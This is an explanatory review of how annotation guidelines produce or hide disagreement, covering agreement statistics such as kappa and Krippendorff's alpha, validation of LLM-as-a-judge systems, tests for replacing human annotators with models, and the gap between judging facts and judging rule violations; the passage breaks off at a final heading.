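*Defining and Detecting Vulnerability in Human Evaluation Guidelines* (2024) lists eight recurring faults in guidelines for people who assess machine-written text, including ambiguous definitions, rating scales whose points are not explained, and missing instructions for edge cases. According to *Thomson* (2026), 77% of the guidelines analysed from major language-technology venues had at least one of the eight faults.

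Projects usually find gaps in their guidelines by trying them on a small sample. For *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), researchers used about 50 pilot items to find missing rules, answered annotators' questions and revised the guidelines. Five annotators then labelled each item. All five chose different labels for only about 1% of the items, which the researchers take as evidence that the remaining disagreement does not come from unclear guidelines. This is weak evidence, because a missing rule would more often split annotators between two neighbouring labels than among five. Projects may also close gaps by training annotators in person. *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (2025) argues that if annotators need training, the written guidelines are incomplete, and designers should add whatever the training teaches.

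Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease (2021), in *In Search of Ambiguity*, instead ask the crowd to look for gaps before the labelling begins. Their workflow has three stages:

1. **Find:** workers read a question such as "Is there a dog in this image?", search the internet for images whose answer is unclear, and give each a short tag such as "toy dog".
2. **Resolve:** the requester, meaning whoever commissioned the labels, picks some of these images and decides the answer for each.
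3. **Label:** workers label the real data, with the resolved examples added to the instructions.

Workers found cases that the researchers had not expected. One submitted a Chihuahua with the tag "toy dog", and the researchers learned that the term also refers to small breeds. Another submitted a photograph of a man, which looked like spam until the researchers recognised him as the television personality Dog the Bounty Hunter. When workers could see earlier finds, 14 of 15 submissions were valid, but the researchers expected only five to be useful in practice. When people worked alone, nine of 15 were valid, and the researchers expected four to be useful.

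To test the last stage, Pradhan and colleagues gave each of three questions two possible meanings. They assigned nine workers to each version of the instructions and measured how often the workers' labels for a set of 40 images matched the intended meaning.

| Question and intended meaning | No examples | Random examples | Ambiguous images | Tags only | Images and tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
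| Dog: real dogs | 75.6% | 83.0% | 88.0% | 91.0% | 91.4% |
| Dog: real dogs, wolves and foxes | 70.1% | 66.4% | 89.5% | 91.0% | 87.0% |
| Fake dog: animals that resemble dogs | 47.8% | 59.0% | 68.5% | 79.0% | 81.8% |
| Fake dog: toys, statues, cartoons and other objects | 78.7% | 85.5% | 85.8% | 87.0% | 86.4% |
| Toy dog: small breeds | 69.1% | 78.7% | 89.2% | 91.0% | 88.3% |
| Toy dog: children's toys | 92.9% | 96.0% | 93.5% | 96.9% | 96.6% |

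Ambiguous examples helped most where the intended meaning was unusual. A requester might want wolves counted as dogs to train a machine to avoid animals. In that task, workers with random examples got only about 42% of the ambiguous images right, and the majority vote of nine workers was wrong. More votes would not have corrected this, because the workers shared an interpretation that the requester did not want. Workers also generalised from the examples. After seeing a robot dog labelled "no", they nearly always rejected stuffed toys, which the instructions did not mention. Wolves and foxes remained harder, perhaps because workers could not always tell them from dogs. Small differences in the table mean little because there were so few images and workers.

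Language models can also search for gaps. He and colleagues had six models label 6,595 remarks from tutoring sessions with an early version of the guidelines. For each remark they calculated

*D* = −Σ *p*<sub>*c*</sub> log<sub>2</sub> *p*<sub>*c*</sub> / log<sub>2</sub> *n*

where *p*<sub>*c*</sub> is the share of models that chose label *c*, and *n* is the number of models. *D* is 0 if all six agree and 1 if all six differ, while an even split between two labels gives 0.39. High values suggest an ambiguity, a missing rule or a difficult boundary. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) supports this assumption, with evidence that models tend to disagree about the same texts that divide attentive people.

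The models can locate a gap in the guidelines, but they can't determine how the experts would want a case labelled. He and colleagues therefore asked experts to label the disputed remarks and explain their reasons, and a model turned their answers into new rules. With the revised guidelines, models matched the experts' labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for guidelines that two experts had refined over six months. Two methods that rewrote the instructions without experts did worse than the unrevised draft. The comparison measures how well guidelines work for models, and the version refined by the two experts might still be better for people.

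### Linking each label to a rule

Two annotators can agree on a label for different reasons, and you can't tell this from the label alone. Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024) address this in *Let Guidelines Guide You*. Their annotators never see the labels. They choose the guideline clauses that apply to an item, and a table drawn up by the researchers converts each clause into a label. Hiding the labels prevents annotators from picking a label first and then looking for a justification. If the researchers later decide that a clause should lead to a different label, they can change the table without having the data annotated again.

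Ruggeri and colleagues tried this with four annotators and 200 sentences from news articles. Five clauses described subjective sentences and seven described objective ones. One pair assigned labels in the usual way, and the other chose a clause for each sentence. The second pair chose different clauses for 115 sentences, but for 66 of these (57%) the resulting label was the same. In an ordinary dataset, those 66 would appear as agreement. The pair discussed their differences, and in 25 cases they settled on a clause that neither had chosen at first.

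Members of the other pair reported that they relied more on their own criteria as the study went on, and consulted the guidelines mainly for difficult sentences. They may simply have learned the rules, but nobody can check this from their labels. Choosing clauses took about 150 minutes per 100 sentences, compared with 60 minutes for labels. It didn't improve agreement on the final labels either, which was slightly lower than the other pair's in both halves of the data. An annotator can also misread a clause, so the method shows the annotator's reasoning but doesn't guarantee that it is correct.

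### Vague criteria and overlapping categories

Annotators may disagree because a criterion is vague or because an item fits two categories, and the two problems need different fixes. Rair and colleagues developed a way to distinguish them before a project settles on gold labels. They used nine criteria in three categories: performance and efficiency, user experience and brand value, and obligation and safety. Five language models answered a question about each criterion for 4,699 sentences, mostly in French.

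To find vague criteria, the researchers calculated how often the models split three to two on each question. They counted only the sentences for which at least one model had answered "yes". Otherwise, a rarely relevant criterion would look clear simply because the models agreed that it didn't apply. When the question was whether something was a mandatory requirement, the models split three to two on 38.2% of these sentences and unanimously answered "yes" on only 20.1%. The wording leaves open whether "mandatory" means required by law, by contract or for practical reasons. The question about perceived quality was clearer, with 23.3% close splits and 44.9% unanimous answers, perhaps because words such as "premium" make the answer obvious.

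Of the 1,951 sentences that fitted at least one category, Rair and colleagues found that 870 (44.6%) fitted two or more. Their example is "This runs 10× faster and feels intuitive", which is about both performance and user experience. Annotators can agree on everything the sentence states and still choose different categories, because the guidelines require one label without specifying which takes priority. Clearer definitions wouldn't fix this, so the designers need to add a priority rule or accept more than one label. The 44.6% figure counts a sentence as fitting a category if at least one of five models answered "yes". When at least three had to agree, the overlap fell to 36.4%.

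The researchers compared these results with the judgements of five procurement experts on 389 of the sentences. The experts split most often between performance and user experience (37.5% of the sentences that fitted any category), the pair where the models had also found the most overlap. The other two pairs divided the experts on 16.5% and 14.9%. The method therefore identified the boundary that divided the experts most, though this is a modest test with only three pairs to compare. The method can't determine whether a split is a fault, because the designers of a descriptive task may have left a criterion open on purpose.

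### Whether to resolve every disagreement

Oortwijn and colleagues hold that gold labels should have an agreement of exactly 1. They accept different answers only if the task is meant to collect them. Otherwise, they regard disagreement as a sign of poor design or instructions. For example, annotators in an earlier study disagreed about whether some, most or all missiles explode. Some missiles actually explode, but nearly all could. On this view, the designers should specify which sense they mean instead of keeping both answers or discarding the item.

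The procedure proposed by Oortwijn and colleagues requires annotators to agree on the key concepts, label separately, compare their answers and trace each disagreement to a cause. The cause may be an unclear task, unequal expertise, inconsistency by one annotator, different readings of the text or a simple mistake. Annotators then correct their labels, argue for their readings or return to an earlier step. Oortwijn and colleagues strongly advise against letting a "dictator" settle the remaining disagreements, because a forced decision hides the fault in the guidelines. If annotators still can't agree, the project should flag and report the disputed items.

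In the Quine project, agreement rose from about 0.65 to 1. But any procedure that continues until everyone agrees will reach 1 if it succeeds, so the final figure is weak evidence of the labels' quality. In one case, two annotators labelled a paragraph 0 and the third labelled it 1, then adopted the majority's reading after discussion. A different team might have agreed on other labels, but Oortwijn and colleagues did not test this. They also concede that their procedure is poorly suited to crowdsourcing, where workers seldom meet.

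Kraus and Kroll think that the right treatment of disagreement depends on how subjective the task is. They adopt a scale with three levels from a 1999 paper by Potter and Levine-Donnerstein:

- **Manifest content** is directly observable, such as how often the name "Susan" occurs in a document. Disagreement is an error, and designers should remove it.
- **Latent pattern content** can be defined well in guidelines, but some items remain open to reasonable disagreement, such as an image that is truly ambiguous.
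- **Latent projective content** requires annotators to draw on their own background and beliefs, for example to identify sexist or political language. Here disagreement is information that designers should keep.

They warn that exhaustive rules can do harm at the subjective end of the scale by replacing the everyday understanding that the project wanted to capture, and they give the UCLA study as their example. They also reject the idea that every answer to a subjective question is equally valid, since people still misread instructions and lose concentration. They recommend short tasks, practice rounds and pilots to reduce such errors before anyone interprets the disagreement.

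Their own case study shows how hard this is. A technology company was choosing between two filters that block controversial questions to a chatbot. Eighty people each judged ten questions from a set of 50 that only the stricter filter had blocked. They were asked whether a reply would require personal opinions or values, and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no". Agreement was only 0.21, which Kraus and Kroll treat as a natural result for a subjective task. But they did not ask people for their reasons, and their definition of a personal opinion includes any assertion "over which reasonable people would disagree", so some of the variation may come from different guesses about what other people would dispute. The researchers then averaged the answers and chose the stricter filter, so the minority's views did not affect the outcome.

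The two positions conflict most over concepts such as hate speech. Kraus and Kroll would expect lasting disagreement, while Oortwijn and colleagues could cite the kappa of 0.78 as proof that better instructions remove most of it. Both have a point, because the detailed guidelines changed what the annotators were measuring. Labels made with those guidelines show which posts meet a set of written criteria, while the personal-judgement group's labels show which posts people in the United Kingdom find hateful. A company enforcing a policy needs to know which posts meet the criteria and should resolve disagreements about that. Personal judgements are more suitable for predicting how readers will react, and that use loses information whenever the guidelines suppress a disagreement. A project should therefore consider the purpose of its labels before the scale, which is more useful as a warning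 of how much a single rule will leave out.

### What guidelines leave open

Designers who want to eliminate disagreement can only approximate a complete set of rules. Röttger and colleagues point out that even long legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation. Annotators must use their own judgement where the guidelines have gaps, and their biases may persist even where the guidelines are explicit.

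Rair and colleagues conclude that revising guidelines moves disagreement around without eliminating it. Their experts' question about reputation combined verifiable facts, such as awards and certificates, with vaguer claims of prestige, and the models split three to two on 34% of the relevant sentences. The experts moved the verifiable facts into a separate question. The models split on this somewhat less often (28.6%), but it applied to only 1.8% of all sentences. The experts then combined the claims of prestige with perceived quality, which had been the clearest of the original nine questions. Close splits on the combined question rose to 32%, from 23.3% for perceived quality alone.

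Röttger and colleagues recommend recruiting annotators with varied backgrounds and experiences even for prescriptive tasks. If all the annotators have similar views, they will probably fill a gap in the guidelines in the same way, so nobody will notice the gap from their labels.

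## Expressing tolerance in agreement statistics and scoring

Projects usually calculate an agreement coefficient such as kappa to find out whether their guidelines have worked. Before calculating one, somebody has to decide which differences between labels count as disagreement and how much each one counts, so the coefficient is less neutral than it looks. Researchers who use the standard formula accept its defaults for both decisions.

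### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa, a standard coefficient for two annotators, corrects for chance agreement as follows:

*κ* = (*A*<sub>o</sub> − *A*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *A*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *A*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement, the share of items that both annotators labelled the same way. *A*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance if each annotator used each label as often as they actually did but assigned the labels at random.

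Suppose two annotators sort 100 online comments into "none" (nothing objectionable), "rude" and "hateful", with these invented results:

| | B: none | B: rude | B: hateful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: none** | 51 | 10 | 0 | 61 |
| **A: rude** | 10 | 15 | 2 | 27 |
| **A: hateful** | 0 | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| **Total** | 61 | 27 | 12 | 100 |

They agree on 51 + 15 + 10 = 76 comments, so *A*<sub>o</sub> is 0.76. By chance, both would choose "none" for 0.61 × 0.61 = 0.372 of the comments, "rude" for 0.073 and "hateful" for 0.014, which makes *A*<sub>e</sub> about 0.459. Kappa is therefore 0.301 / 0.541, or 0.56.

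### Weighting the disagreements

Plain kappa treats every disagreement as equally serious. A weighted form lets researchers change this:

*κ*<sub>w</sub> = 1 − *D*<sub>o</sub> / *D*<sub>e</sub>

*D*<sub>o</sub> is the observed disagreement and *D*<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement expected by chance. To calculate each, researchers multiply the share of items with a given pair of labels by that pair's weight, then add up the results for all pairs. Identical labels have a weight of 0. If every other pair has a weight of 1, the formula gives unweighted kappa.

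A platform might delete hateful comments and leave everything else online. Whether a comment is labelled "none" or "rude" then makes no difference, so the designer can give that pair a weight of 0. The 20 disagreements between "none" and "rude" no longer count, which leaves four. The expected disagreement also falls, from 0.541 to 0.211, because many of the disagreements expected by chance are between the same two labels. The coefficient rises to 1 − 0.04 / 0.211 = 0.81.

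Another platform might send a warning to anyone who posts a rude or hateful comment, so its designer would tolerate differences between "rude" and "hateful" instead. This removes only four disagreements, and the coefficient is 0.58.

| Differences tolerated | Observed disagreement | Expected disagreement | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.24 | 0.541 | 0.56 |
| "none" and "rude" | 0.04 | 0.211 | 0.81 |
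| "rude" and "hateful" | 0.20 | 0.476 | 0.58 |
| both of these pairs | 0 | 0.146 | 1.00 |

Researchers usually treat 0.80 as good and 0.67 as the minimum. The coefficient for the same 200 labels can meet both cut-offs or neither, depending on which disagreements the designer tolerates. With both pairs tolerated, the coefficient is 1, even though the annotators chose different labels for 24 comments, because no comment got "none" from one annotator and "hateful" from the other. A coefficient is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers also publish the weights.

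Tolerating one pair in this example has the same effect as merging the two labels before calculating plain kappa. A project that merges "none" and "rude" because its agreement is too low has widened its limits, even if it calls the change a simplification.

When labels have a natural order, researchers often use ready-made weights. Linear weights count a two-step difference twice as heavily as a one-step difference, and quadratic weights count it four times as heavily. The example scores 0.65 with linear weights and 0.76 with quadratic ones, so this routine choice determines whether the data reach 0.67. Both schemes also give the same weight to confusing "none" with "rude" as to confusing "rude" with "hateful", although these errors are not equally serious for the platform that deletes hateful comments.

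Krippendorff's alpha has the same form, 1 − *D*<sub>o</sub> / *D*<sub>e</sub>, but it works with any number of annotators and with missing labels. It calculates the disagreement expected by chance from all annotators' pooled labels. Its weights come from a distance function, a rule that assigns a number to each pair of labels. The simplest rule assigns 0 to identical labels and 1 to all other pairs, while a rule for numerical scores may use the squared difference. In the example, alpha is 0.56, 0.81 and 0.58 for the same three choices. A designer who has decided which disagreements are acceptable can write that decision into the distance function, where other people can inspect it.

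Weights are imprecise, however, because each one applies to a pair of labels throughout the dataset. If a designer reduces the penalty for disagreement between "painting" and "bird" because both are acceptable for a painted bird, the same reduction will apply when one annotator mislabels a photograph of a live bird as "painting".

### Where the cut-offs come from

The cut-offs of 0.67 and 0.80 come from content analysis, the systematic coding of texts in communication research. Klaus Krippendorff, after whom alpha is named, recommended relying on results above 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions from those between 0.67 and 0.80. Language researchers adopted the practice after Carletta (1996), in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, pointed out that discourse and dialogue researchers were defending their labels with several statistics that were hard to interpret or compare.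 Carletta proposed that they use kappa, as content analysts had done when they faced the same problem.

Researchers have used kappa without agreeing on what it measures. Craggs and McGee Wood (2005) found that one labelling manual used it to assess accuracy, while other researchers connected it with the objectivity of decisions. Carletta connected it with how well researchers understand the judgements they ask for.

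*Reliability Measurement without Limits* (Reidsma and Carletta, 2008) challenged the cut-offs used by many researchers, who believed that a coefficient of 0.8 guaranteed usable data and that anything below 0.67 was suspect. Reidsma and Carletta showed that machine learning can tolerate much lower agreement if the disagreement looks like random noise. Disagreement that follows a pattern is more dangerous, because a model learns the pattern along with the real regularities in the data, and its test results then look better than they should.

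Of the 100 comments, the 20 that divided the annotators between "none" and "rude" may have been borderline, with both people guessing. A's guesses would then give a model nothing consistent to learn. Or perhaps A considers swearing rude but lets sarcasm pass, and B does the opposite. A model trained on A's labels would then learn to flag swearing and ignore sarcasm. It would score well on new comments labelled by A, although B would reject many of its answers. The table of results is the same in both cases, so kappa is 0.56 in both. If the designer tolerates differences between "none" and "rude", the coefficient rises to 0.81 in both cases, and the pattern of those differences no longer affects it.

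A coefficient can also be high when annotators often disagree on the items that matter most. The annotators disagreed about four of the 14 comments that at least one of them labelled "hateful". The platform that deletes hateful comments would therefore have a coefficient above 0.80, even though its annotators disagreed about more than a quarter of the comments it might delete. Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences of a wrong deletion, which the coefficient does not measure.

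### Asking for every reasonable label

Agreement coefficients are calculated from the labels annotators chose, and annotators often have to choose one label when they would have accepted two. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, examine how this affects the selection of judge models, which are language models that rate the output of other AI systems. Developers usually check a judge model by having several people rate a sample of outputs, reducing those ratings to one gold label per output, and counting how often the model's rating matches the gold label.

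Guerdan and colleagues contrast two ways of asking for a rating. Forced choice requires a rater to select one option, while a response set includes every option the rater considers reasonable. If the question is "Is this toxic?", forced choice allows only "yes" or "no", but a response set can also contain both. They call such a task underspecified because raters can hold more positions than forced choice can record. Adding a "maybe" option would solve this, provided the instructions tell raters to select it whenever both answers are reasonable.

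Their model of the rating process separates three causes of variation:

- **Interpretation:** each rater has a stable response set, consisting of the options they would consistently endorse when working carefully.
- **Error:** a rater may overlook a reasonable option or endorse an unreasonable one, so the response set they report can differ from the stable one.
- **Forced choice:** a rater who considers several options reasonable has to pick one.

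For a single item, they write this as

*O* = *F*(*E* *θ*\*)

where *θ*\* lists how common each stable response set is among the raters. *E* contains the probabilities of reporting each response set given the stable one, and *F* contains the probabilities of picking each option from a reported set. *O* is the resulting distribution of forced-choice answers.

In a hypothetical example, 100 raters judge one comment. Twenty find only "toxic" reasonable, and the other 80 would accept either "toxic" or "not toxic". Eight of those 80 carelessly overlook "toxic", so only 72 report both options. If half of the 72 pick "toxic" when they have to choose, there are 20 + 36 = 56 votes for "toxic" and 44 for "not toxic". The comment appears to divide raters almost evenly, even though all of them would accept "toxic" on careful reflection.

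A different group, in which 56 people accept only "toxic" and 44 accept only "not toxic", would produce the same forced-choice votes, but its members would be in real conflict. Guerdan and colleagues show that for an underspecified task, infinitely many distributions of response sets can produce the same forced-choice result, so collecting more forced-choice votes would not distinguish them.

The model makes the strong assumption that, for any given item, all raters are equally prone to error and resolve their doubts in the same way. An experienced moderator might call every doubtful comment toxic, while someone worried about censorship might call none of them toxic. The researchers acknowledge that real raters may violate the assumption.

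Developers who collect response sets still need a cut-off to decide how a system should treat a comment. For example, they might count a comment as toxic if at least 50% of raters include "toxic" in their response sets. In the imaginary example, 92 people in the first group and 56 in the second include it, so the comment is toxic for both groups at a cut-off of 50% but only for the first at 70%. Guerdan and colleagues describe this cut-off as a policy decision and note that the creators of Civil Comments, a collection of online comments with toxicity ratings, chose 50%. A higher cut-off lets more harmful comments through and a lower one suppresses more harmless ones, so the choice depends on which mistake the developer considers worse.

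#### What happens when developers pick a judge model

Guerdan and colleagues first tested the effect on Civil Comments with five commercial models as judges. The usual validation method selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for response sets. The published version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine models and reports performance losses of up to 31%. Performance here means how well a judge does what developers want it to do, which is either to decide which outputs to block or to estimate how many outputs have some property, such as toxicity.

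The loss arises because people and models differ in how they choose when more than one option seems reasonable. To measure this, Guerdan and colleagues asked models both to pick one option and to mark every option that was reasonable. They then calculated how often a model that picked the negative option also marked the positive one as reasonable. For judgements of whether summaries were fluent, this rate ranged from about 10% to 53% across judge models. Two models can therefore mark the same options as reasonable but give different forced-choice answers, or give the same answer after marking different options. On the fluency task, one common measure of agreement ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo highest, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the least biased estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo instead added 0.28 to the error, on a scale from 0 to 1.

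The evidence about human raters is weaker. The existing datasets contained only forced-choice ratings from people, so the researchers did not know which other options those people would have accepted. They assumed a range of possible rates and used these to reconstruct the response sets. The 31% figure is therefore the largest loss under assumptions about human raters that nobody has checked for these tasks. Some rankings changed even when the researchers assumed that people had no hidden second answer, so the general problem does not depend on the exact figure.

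They recommend removing the ambiguity from the task where possible and otherwise collecting response sets. Developers who already have forced-choice data can collect both kinds of rating for a small sample. In the experiments, 100 items rated both ways were enough to select judges almost as well as complete response sets did. If developers can't collect new ratings, they should compare the full spread of human answers with the model's, rather than single labels. Response sets may take raters more effort and so cost more.

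### Accepting several labels in scoring

Developers can also list the acceptable labels for each item in the test itself. *MAFALDA* (Helwe, Calamai and colleagues, 2023) does this for fallacies, arguments whose premises do not establish their conclusion. One example is the argument that a candidate will win the next New Hampshire primary because he won the last one. If the earlier victory has no bearing on the next, this is false causality. If winning made the candidate better known, the earlier victory is a real cause but the argument leaves out all the others, which makes it causal oversimplification. Helwe and colleagues consider both labels defensible and do not want to penalise a model for giving either.

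Their dataset contains 200 annotated texts with 260 fallacies, each with a written justification. For each fallacious passage, the gold standard lists a set of labels, and a model needs to give only one of them. The set may include "no fallacy", which makes labelling the passage optional. If a passage contains two separate fallacies, it appears in the gold standard twice and the model has to find both. The format therefore distinguishes alternative readings from answers that are all correct at once, a distinction Schouten and colleagues' annotators had to resolve by discussion.

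The score for comparing a model's answer with an annotated passage is

*C* = (|*p* ∩ *g*| / *h*) × [*l* ∈ *L*<sub>*g*</sub>]

where *p* is the passage that the model marked, *g* is the annotated passage, and |*p* ∩ *g*| is the length of their overlap. The expression in square brackets is 1 if the model's label *l* belongs to the accepted set *L*<sub>*g*</sub>, and 0 otherwise. For precision, which measures how many of the model's answers are right, *h* is the length of the model's passage. For recall, which measures how much of the required material the model found, *h* is the length of the annotated passage. Each answer or required passage receives the score of its best match, and the final figures are averages.

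For instance, suppose a text has a two-sentence passage that may be labelled "false causality" or "causal oversimplification", and a one-sentence passage that may be labelled "appeal to ridicule" or "no fallacy", so that marking it is optional. A model marks only the first sentence of the longer passage and labels it "false causality". Its precision is 1, because its only label is acceptable. Its recall is 0.5, because it labelled half of the required passage and isn't penalised for skipping the optional one. If the model also labels the optional passage "appeal to ridicule", neither figure changes. If it labels that passage "personal attack" instead, precision falls to 0.5.

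The accepted set *L*<sub>*g*</sub> is an acceptable range in the sense of *A*<sub>*t*</sub>(*x*), with the limits stated separately for each item. Anyone who disputes whether a label should count can find the item and read the justification, which is a considerable advantage over a weight that applies to the whole dataset.

The quality of the limits still depends on how labels are added to the accepted set. Helwe and colleagues allow one annotator to list alternatives, a group to keep several labels when it can't reach consensus, or independent annotators to combine their answers. Simply combining answers would add mistakes to the set. In the riboflavin example from Palomaki and colleagues, it would have made "manifestation" acceptable because one person chose it. The scoring also gives every accepted label equal credit, even if annotators overwhelmingly preferred one.

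Accepting more labels per item also makes a test easier. A model that guesses at random among 20 labels has a 5% chance of matching a single gold label and a 20% chance of matching one in a set of four. Unlike kappa, precision and recall do not correct for chance, so a higher score may only reflect looser limits.

### Testing whether a model can replace annotators

A developer who wants a model to label the rest of a dataset has to decide how much it may disagree with people. Demanding a perfect match would be unreasonable, because people don't match each other either. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, use the disagreement among the human annotators as the standard. They recommend at least three annotators and find that 50 to 100 items are usually enough. The test has four steps:

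1. Leave out one annotator.
2. For each item, compare how well the model's label and the absent annotator's label match the labels of the remaining annotators. The better match wins, and a tie counts as a win for both.
3. Calculate the share of items that each of them won. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus a margin, *ε*.
4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

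Suppose that on 100 items, a model and an annotator tie 60 times, the model is better 18 times and the annotator is better 22 times. Ties count for both, so the model's share is 78% and the annotator's is 82%. With a margin of 0.2, the model beats this annotator. With a margin of 0.1 it does not, because 100 items are too few to establish that the true gap is smaller than the margin.

Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 if the annotators are experts, 0.15 if they are skilled workers such as trained students, and 0.1 if they are crowd workers, mainly because replacing an expert saves more money than replacing a crowd worker. They also recommend smaller margins when the annotators are unreliable. When they varied the margin for four models on ten datasets, nearly every model failed on all the datasets with a margin below 0.05, and nearly every model passed on all of them with a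 margin above 0.3. They accept any margin that researchers can justify, and mention the consequences of mistakes as one consideration. In a field such as medicine, where experts are expensive but mistakes can be serious, that consideration favours a smaller margin than the suggested 0.2.

With the suggested margins, at least one of six models passed on nine of the ten datasets under some form of prompting. The overall verdicts did not show differences within tasks. For images of skin lesions, all the models tested passed on questions about colour but performed poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. A developer who tested only the combined ratings could approve a model that is unsuitable for part of the job.

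Frequent ties can also make the test too lenient. In one set of summaries, 89% received the top score for consistency with the original article. A model that gave every summary the top score would tie at least 89% of the time and pass, even though it could not recognise a bad one. Calderon and colleagues propose giving more weight to items with rarer labels to prevent this.

Calderon and colleagues also prove that when the test measures matches between labels, a model that always gives the majority's answer wins or ties on every item. Such a model would never report a minority view, which is one way majority vote can act as a hidden limit on disagreement. For hate speech, they note that the only annotator to recognise a comment as offensive often belongs to an underrepresented group. They suggest giving more weight to such annotators or to items that one person flagged. Researchers would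 then have to decide whose judgement should get extra weight, and how much.

#### A margin that depends on human disagreement

The original test requires the same annotators to label many of the same items, which is rare in crowdsourcing. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items and three human labels for each, replaces one of the three with the model's label, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. The model passes if there is strong evidence that any fall in agreement is smaller than a margin.

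By default, the margin is 10% of the human disagreement. If three human labels per item give an alpha of 0.90, the disagreement is 0.10, and replacing one label may lower alpha by at most 0.01. If alpha is 0.60, it may fall by 0.04. The limit is therefore looser where people disagree more. This seems sensible when the disagreement reflects a subjective question. But alpha is also low when guidelines are unclear or annotators are careless, and the model then gets a looser limit because of those faults.

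When human agreement is very low, the margin becomes wide enough for a useless model to pass. In simulations, a model that answered at random sometimes passed when human agreement was below 0.1, but never when it was above 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only if agreement is at least 0.2. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, only the group with detailed guidelines was clearly above that level, so the test may be unsuitable for the subjective tasks that most need a limit.

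Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt, 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%) passed. With the best prompt for each combination, 95 (47%) passed. The task mattered more than the prompt. Every model passed on sentiment in restaurant reviews, and none passed on a hate-speech dataset with the standard prompt. For one image dataset, the verdicts could be checked against independent correct answers. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, and none of the 36 less accurate ones. This is good evidence that the test works where a correct answer exists.

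In 49 of the 71 passes, replacing a person with the model raised agreement. Higher agreement is welcome if the goal is one reliable label per item, but if the goal is to preserve different views, it may mean that the model has hidden some of them. Omar and colleagues therefore offer a stricter version, in which a model fails if it changes agreement by more than the margin in either direction.

They also offer a version that tests each group of annotators separately, and they applied it to ratings of whether chatbot conversations were safe. Four models passed when the researchers pooled all the annotators. When they required a model to pass in each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only one passed. The other three failed among the Latinx annotators, whose disagreement with the models was not visible in the pooled result.

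## Why judgements about norms are harder to bound than judgements of fact

A designer who knows which differences between labels are acceptable can express that decision as a weight, a list of accepted labels or a margin. Making that decision is harder when a label marks something as breaking a norm, a standard for what people should or should not do. Suppose a dress code forbids short skirts. If annotators agree that a skirt in a photograph is short, the outfit seems to break the code, so a developer could collect labels for the facts and let software apply the rule. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether this gives the same result as asking people directly about violations.

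### The same items under two questions

The researchers wrote a fictional rule for each of four settings. Each rule names three features, and an image or comment with any one of them breaks the rule. For each setting, they chose 2,000 images or comments and recruited people in the United States and Canada through Mechanical Turk.

One group judged only whether each feature was present and never saw the rule. The researchers counted a violation whenever a person answered "yes" to at least one feature. A second group read the rule, judged whether the item broke it, and then selected the features that justified their answer. Twenty people from each group labelled every item, and nobody belonged to both groups for the same setting.

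| Setting | Features that break the rule | Annotators (facts / violation) | Extra violations in the facts group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office or school dress code | high skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or skirt | 439 / 601 | under 8 points |
| School meals | high sugar content; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 241 / 262 | 15 to 20 points |
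| Dogs in an apartment building | large; not well groomed; appears aggressive | 402 / 573 | 15 to 20 points |
| Comments on a forum | negative remarks about race, religion or similar traits; threats; obscene language | 268 / 258 | under 8 points |

The last column gives the average difference in the percentage of people whose answers amounted to a violation. In all four settings, people were less likely to find a violation than to find the facts that constitute one. A gap of 15 points can easily change a majority vote. If 60% of the facts group gave answers that imply a violation, only 45% of the other group might find one.

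Part of the gap could come from how the researchers combined the answers, since ticking any one feature would count as a violation. Someone with a 10% chance of wrongly ticking each of three absent features has a 27% chance of ticking at least one. But people who knew the rule also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often. They gave those answers as reasons for a verdict, so they may have adjusted the answers to fit the verdict. In a separate check, however, verdicts did not differ significantly when people assessed the features first.

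The researchers also considered whether the facts group lacked context, since an outfit that is revealing for an office may not be for a party. They told a third group what the judgement was about, for example whether clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting", but asked only about features. This group's answers still differed from the direct verdicts in all four settings.

Disagreement about the facts made the problem worse in most settings. The two questions produced significantly different answers for 37.8% of all meals, but for 63.3% of the meals on which the facts group was divided. The forum comments were an exception. Only 3.5% of them received significantly different answers, and the rate was no lower for the clear ones (4.9%).

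Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a verdict could harm someone. A little arithmetic shows how this would work. Let *p* be how likely an annotator thinks it is that a skirt counts as short, *a* the cost of wrongly answering "yes", and *b* the cost of wrongly answering "no". Answering "yes" has the lower expected cost when

*p* > *a* / (*a* + *b*)

If both mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a false accusation is twice as bad as a missed violation, it rises to 0.67. An annotator who is 60% sure would then call the skirt short but not a violation. Two annotators could also be equally sure the skirt is short and give different verdicts because they weigh the mistakes differently, and nothing in the photograph would show which of them is right.

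The researchers did not test this explanation, and it fits some of their results poorly. Rejecting a school meal accuses nobody, yet the meals had the highest share of items with significantly different answers. People may instead have thought the rule was not meant so literally, and that pasta without vegetables is still fit for a school. The researchers also studied only Mechanical Turk workers and invented rules, and deliberately chose items in which at least one feature was arguably present. The size of the gap could be quite different with a real rule and an ordinary sample.

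### Which answer is correct

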